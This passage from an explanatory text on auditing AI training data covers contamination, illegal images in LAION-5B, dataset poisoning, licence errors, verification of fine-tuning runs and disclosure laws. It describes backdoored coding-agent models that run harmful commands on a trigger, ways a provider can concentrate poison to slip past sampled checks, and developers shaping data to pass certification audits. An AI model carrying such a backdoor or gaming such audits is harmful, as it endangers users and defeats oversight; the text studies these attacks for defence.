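A recent date does not guarantee that material is new. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 software projects created after the reported training cut-off dates of three models. A test for memorisation flagged 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model. At the 5% threshold used, a well-calibrated test would flag about 29 by chance if the model had seen none of the projects. New projects often reuse older code and documentation, which probably explains much of the excess.

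New questions in the style of an old benchmark can also miss the effect that Spiesberger and colleagues found, in which training on some questions raised scores on others of the same type. A model trained on thousands of puzzles modelled on a public test would do well on new puzzles from the same template, so comparing its scores on old and new questions would show no inflation. To test the broader skill, the auditor needs questions that require it in a different form. Spiesberger and colleagues tried this for MuSR, using a set of detective stories as the comparison. Olmo 3's score on the stories did not rise, but it was close to guessing before and after, so the stories may have been too hard to reveal a gain.

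## Tracing data to its origin

Searching a corpus for test questions is useful only if the model trained on that corpus. This can be hard to establish, because developers often download datasets that other people assembled, and some of these are only lists of web addresses. Two developers who use the same list a year apart may train on different data. One such list, LAION-5B, contains about 5.8 billion links to images. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

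### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Each entry in LAION-5B contains an image's address, its caption and a few automatic estimates, such as the probability that the image is sexually explicit. In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that the entries included links to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

The law forbids people to search for abuse images, so David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, could not look through the dataset himself. His team instead sent image addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the service accepts five addresses a second by default. At that speed, checking the whole dataset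 would have taken about 37 years.

The team therefore started with the images that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit. It checked them with PhotoDNA and passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such images and could discard false matches. LAION-5B also includes a numerical representation of each image's content, which the team used to find hundreds of thousands of entries similar to the confirmed images and check those with PhotoDNA too. To find abuse images that nobody had yet listed, the team used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and sent the top results to the Canadian centre.

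Choosing images by risk worked well here because the explicitness score was closely related to the fault, unlike most of the warning indicators in TEMPER. But the team checked few low-scoring images, so it could not tell how many it had missed. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team had found. About 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked, and some of the images at those addresses may still have been online when developers downloaded them for training.

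### Why the filters missed them

When LAION withdrew the dataset, it said it had developed "rigorous filters" for illegal content before publication. The filters used software to judge what an image showed and compared the result with a list of keywords. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords made little sense. "Underaged", for example, is a legal category that an image model does not really recognise.

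Blocking disreputable websites would not have been enough either. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the images came from many kinds of site, including mainstream social media.

In Thiel's view, LAION could have removed every *known* abuse image while assembling the dataset by working with a child-safety organisation. These organisations keep fingerprints of the images they have identified, and software can check every new image against these fingerprints.

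### Making the cleaned version

To make the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, LAION obtained lists of hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove abuse images from the internet (LAION, 2024). A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and identical files have identical hashes.

The two organisations supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION had already calculated hashes of the images in LAION-5B in early 2023 for a different purpose, and it compared the supplied hashes with those. It found 2,236 matching links, or 0.000038% of the dataset, and removed them without opening any.

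That is about one link in 2.6 million. By the rule of three, a random sample of 7.8 million links would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such link, if all the links still worked. PhotoDNA could have checked that sample in 18 days. A match would have been enough to show that the dataset had a problem, but not to remove the problem.

If LAION had deleted only the matching links, anyone with the old and new versions could have compared them and obtained a list of addresses for suspected abuse images. Thiel had raised this problem with Hendrix and doubted that anyone could clean the dataset by removing a few thousand links. LAION also removed every entry that had both an explicitness score above 0.95 and suspicious words in its text. This deleted about 65 million entries, and the 2,236 matching links are now hidden among them. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries.

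LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links are probably dead. The total number of abuse images in the dataset could be higher, since the search could not find images that nobody had reported and could miss known images that someone had resized. The explicitness score helps with both problems but can also miss images, since 92 of those Thiel had found scored below 0.95.

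The cleaning also came too late for models already trained on the dataset, which Thiel considers more harmful than the dataset itself. Users of those models could at least have learned about the problem from a record of which models had used LAION-5B.

### Images that change after someone lists them

LAION had calculated its hashes in 2023 to prevent a different problem. Domain names are rented, and if an owner stops paying, someone else can take over the domain and replace the images at every address on it.

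In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that for $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, an earlier dataset from the same organisation. That is about 40,000 images, compared with the 250 documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. The attacker would not have needed to get past LAION's filters, because they had already examined the original images.

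A *cryptographic hash* can detect the replacement. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a new file that matches the hash of an existing one. The publisher calculates a hash for each image and releases the hash with the link. The developer downloads the image, recalculates the hash and discards the image if the hashes differ.

Websites often change images for harmless reasons, and the check rejects those images too. If a site compresses its photographs to save space, none of the hashes match and the developer loses sound data. The problem would be worse for web pages, since a page that displays today's date has a new hash every day. PhotoDNA's fingerprints are designed to survive small changes such as resizing, which makes them better for finding copies of a known image, but they cannot prove that a file is unchanged.

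Like source data verification, a hash check cannot show whether the original was sound. LAION-5B's illegal images had hashes too, and a developer who checked them would have confirmed that the images were the ones LAION had recorded. Those images may also differ from the ones the filters processed, because LAION assembled the links in 2022 but calculated the hashes in early 2023. If someone replaced an image in between, the replacement would have received a valid hash.

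LAION used the hash function MD5, for which people can now create two different files with the same hash. An attacker could put one of these files on the web before LAION calculated its hashes and later replace it with the other, and the hash would still match. The newer function SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

### Wrong licences

Even when a file is unchanged, the description that accompanies it may be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their creators and recorded the creators' licence terms. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that popular dataset-hosting sites stated no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that the error rate for licences was more than 50%.

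The two figures cannot both be shares of all the datasets unless missing licences also count as errors. If the 50% applies only to datasets that stated a licence, fewer than 15% of all the datasets had a correct one. A developer who kept only datasets labelled as free for commercial use would then lose many that were free and might still include some that were not.

An auditor could detect errors this common by tracing 100 random datasets to their origins. Correcting the errors takes much longer, because someone has to trace every dataset. Many datasets combine several older ones, each with its own terms, so one wrong label can spread to every dataset built from the mislabeled one.

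The audit covered fine-tuning datasets, which usually have identifiable creators. The Initiative's method would be much harder to apply to a web crawl, where every page may have a different owner and most have no stated licence.

### Poisoned datasets and poisoned models

A dataset can also be malicious even if it comes from the person named on its page. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers warned developers about this in an account of attacks on coding agents, which are models that write and run programs on a user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can cause an agent to run an attacker's code. It focuses on training after pretraining, where developers often reuse small datasets and finished models from public websites.

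Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which measured the danger. The team fine-tuned two open-weight models on partly poisoned data so that a trigger in the material an agent was reading would make it issue a harmful command. The attack succeeded in up to 96.2% of attempts. The poisoned data alone made the models worse at programming, but further training restored their performance without removing the backdoor. Some of the poisoned models scored higher on standard benchmarks than the clean model, which would give people a reason to download them.

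In this experiment the attacker publishes a finished model, so its users have no training data to inspect. Syros and colleagues point out that no established procedure can certify such a model as free of backdoors. An auditor therefore needs to know both which model a developer started from and which data the developer added.

*Provenance records* can include hashes, digital signatures that identify the publisher, and a history of the datasets and models used to make a new one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that such records improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely. They may be most useful after someone discovers a fault. If a dataset turns out to contain poison, an auditor can use the records to identify every model trained on it, much as a manufacturer uses a batch number to recall a faulty drug.

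### Committing to the data in advance

Provenance records depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. A developer could give an auditor a clean corpus and train on a different one, and sampling from the clean corpus would not reveal this. To prevent this, the developer can *commit* to the data by giving the auditor a hash of it before training. The developer can keep the data private but cannot change it later without changing the hash.

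The auditor also needs evidence that the developer trained on the committed data. One way to provide it is AFTUNE, a system that Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, designed for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. The client supplies the data but never sees the model's parameters, and wants to know that the provider has not added poison or skipped part of the work. The check has five steps:

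1. The client calculates a hash of the data, and the provider publishes a hash of the starting model.
2. The provider divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps.
3. During training, the provider records what enters and leaves each block and sends the client hashes of these records.
4. After training, the client chooses some blocks at random.
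5. A protected part of the provider's computer, which the provider cannot tamper with, repeats the calculations in those blocks and compares the results with the records.

The provider must send the hashes before it knows which blocks the client will choose. It also cannot invent a record for one block alone, because that block's output must match the next block's input. The repeated calculation never matches the original exactly, because different processors round numbers differently. In the study's tests, however, effective tampering with the model's parameters during training changed them far more than rounding did.

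Recording everything is practical for fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, it added 21% to the training time with blocks of four layers and eight steps. But the records took up 146 gigabytes for 2,048 examples. At that rate, a million examples would need about 71 terabytes, so pretraining on billions of documents would require much sparser records.

### Why checking the inputs is cheaper

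If a provider tampers with *k* blocks and the client checks a random share *f* of all blocks, the chance of detection is approximately 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The same formula applies to *k* poisoned documents when a reader checks a random share *f* of all documents and recognizes every poisoned one they read. A provider who knows this will put all the poison in consecutive steps to affect as few blocks as possible.

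The client can respond by checking only the blocks where training examples enter the model. If the provider replaces some examples with poisoned ones and then trains normally, the later layers still compute correctly on what they receive, so their blocks pass. Only the input blocks contain evidence of the swap. With 32 layers in groups of four, seven of every eight blocks can't reveal it, so most randomly chosen checks would be wasted.

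Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detection when the provider poisons 10% of 2,048 examples.

| Steps per block | Blocks the client checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% of all blocks, at random | 35.9% |
| 8 | 10%, inputs only | 97.8% |
| 4 | 20% of all blocks, at random | 59.0% |
| 4 | 10%, inputs only | 99.9% |

The probabilities for eight-step blocks fit a run of 136 blocks, of which 17 are input blocks and two contain poison. If so, the 10% in the second row is a share of all 136 blocks, and the client checks 14 of the 17 input blocks. Checking only two of the 17, or about one in ten, would detect the poison about 23% of the time. Targeting input blocks still saves a lot of work, because checking 14 of them detects the poison far more often than checking 27 random blocks. With slightly more work, the client could check all 17 and be certain of including the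 poison. That would take about 14 minutes at 48 seconds a block.

Checking a small share of the input blocks is enough to find poison that is spread over many of them. In another example from the study, 1,401 poisoned examples occupy at least 22 input blocks, and checking 10% of all input blocks has a 90% chance of finding at least one poisoned block. But with the same settings, 250 poisoned examples would fit into four blocks. Checking 10% would find the poison only about 34% of the time, and the client would have to check more than half of the input blocks to reach 95%. Donaghy and colleagues identified this weakness in methods that verify a training run by sampling.

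AFTUNE detects only poison that the provider adds after the client has calculated the hash. If the client's data were already poisoned, an honest provider would train on them and every block would pass.

### Honest training on dishonest data

The problem is worse when the party under audit also chooses the training data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) critiques schemes that use cryptography to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy protection without revealing the model. In these schemes, the developer commits to a model and then proves mathematically that it passes the auditor's test.

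The attack leaves the training procedure and the proof intact. A developer who knows the test in advance designs the training data so that a model honestly trained on it passes the test but behaves differently on other data. In one experiment, the certified model scored over 99% on the auditor's data and less than 30% on new examples of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reveal the attack.

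This resembles benchmark contamination, except that the developer arranges it deliberately and receives a valid certificate. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable only if the auditor uses public data, and their designers seem to have intended auditors to use it. AFTUNE, which was not among the nine, certifies only that the provider followed the agreed procedure with the client's data. The critique still applies to anyone who treats proof of correct training as proof of a sound model.

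The proposed remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor tests it on fresh data that are independent of the model and its training data. This prevents the developer from preparing for particular questions, but the auditor needs new data each time the test is repeated.

A model with a backdoor could still earn its certificate honestly, because fresh data are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

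### What the law requires developers to disclose

Few outsiders can inspect a commercial developer's corpus, with or without a hash. Two recent laws require developers to publish summaries instead.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Providers have to describe the types of data, name the main public datasets, and state whether they used licensed data, customers' data or the output of other models. They also have to describe their web crawling and list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. Providers report the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

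The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce it from 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and that Californians can use. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, the collection period, and any cleaning. They must also state whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continued.

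### What an auditor could learn from a summary

If the developers of Stable Diffusion had published such a summary in 2022, it would have named LAION-5B, given the approximate number of images, and explained that LAION had filtered them for illegal content. This information would have been true but would not have revealed the abuse images. After Thiel's report, however, anyone could have learned from the summary that the model had trained on part of a faulty dataset.

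The same is true of poisoning. No summary will reveal 250 poisoned documents among billions. An auditor could use a list of domains to identify sources that outsiders can easily add text to, but the European list omits nine in ten domains, probably including many of the blogs and small news sites where strangers can post comments.

*Contamination* is slightly easier to trace. If a developer stopped collecting data before a benchmark's questions appeared anywhere, the model cannot have learned them from those data, but a later date doesn't show whether it did. The names of public datasets are more useful, because an auditor can download and search those datasets but not private ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found test questions in the data for Olmo 3 by doing this.

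An auditor can look for *corruption* in the same indirect way, by reading a sample of each named public dataset. The sample would overstate the corruption in the training data if the developer had since filtered out most of the faulty text, and the summary's description of cleaning would be too general for the auditor to correct for this.

Summaries are most useful for *provenance failures*. A publisher that finds its domain on the list knows that the developer copied its pages and can ask on what terms. A domain's absence from the list is weak evidence that its pages were not copied, because most domains are not listed. A developer can also make an honest mistake, such as relying on a wrong licence label from a hosting site.

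Outsiders have few ways to check whether a summary is accurate. Website owners can compare it with their own records of visits by the developer's crawler, but only for their own pages. Neither law requires a developer to publish a hash of the corpus. A hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would let a court or regulator that later obtained the data confirm that they were the same data the developer had summarised.
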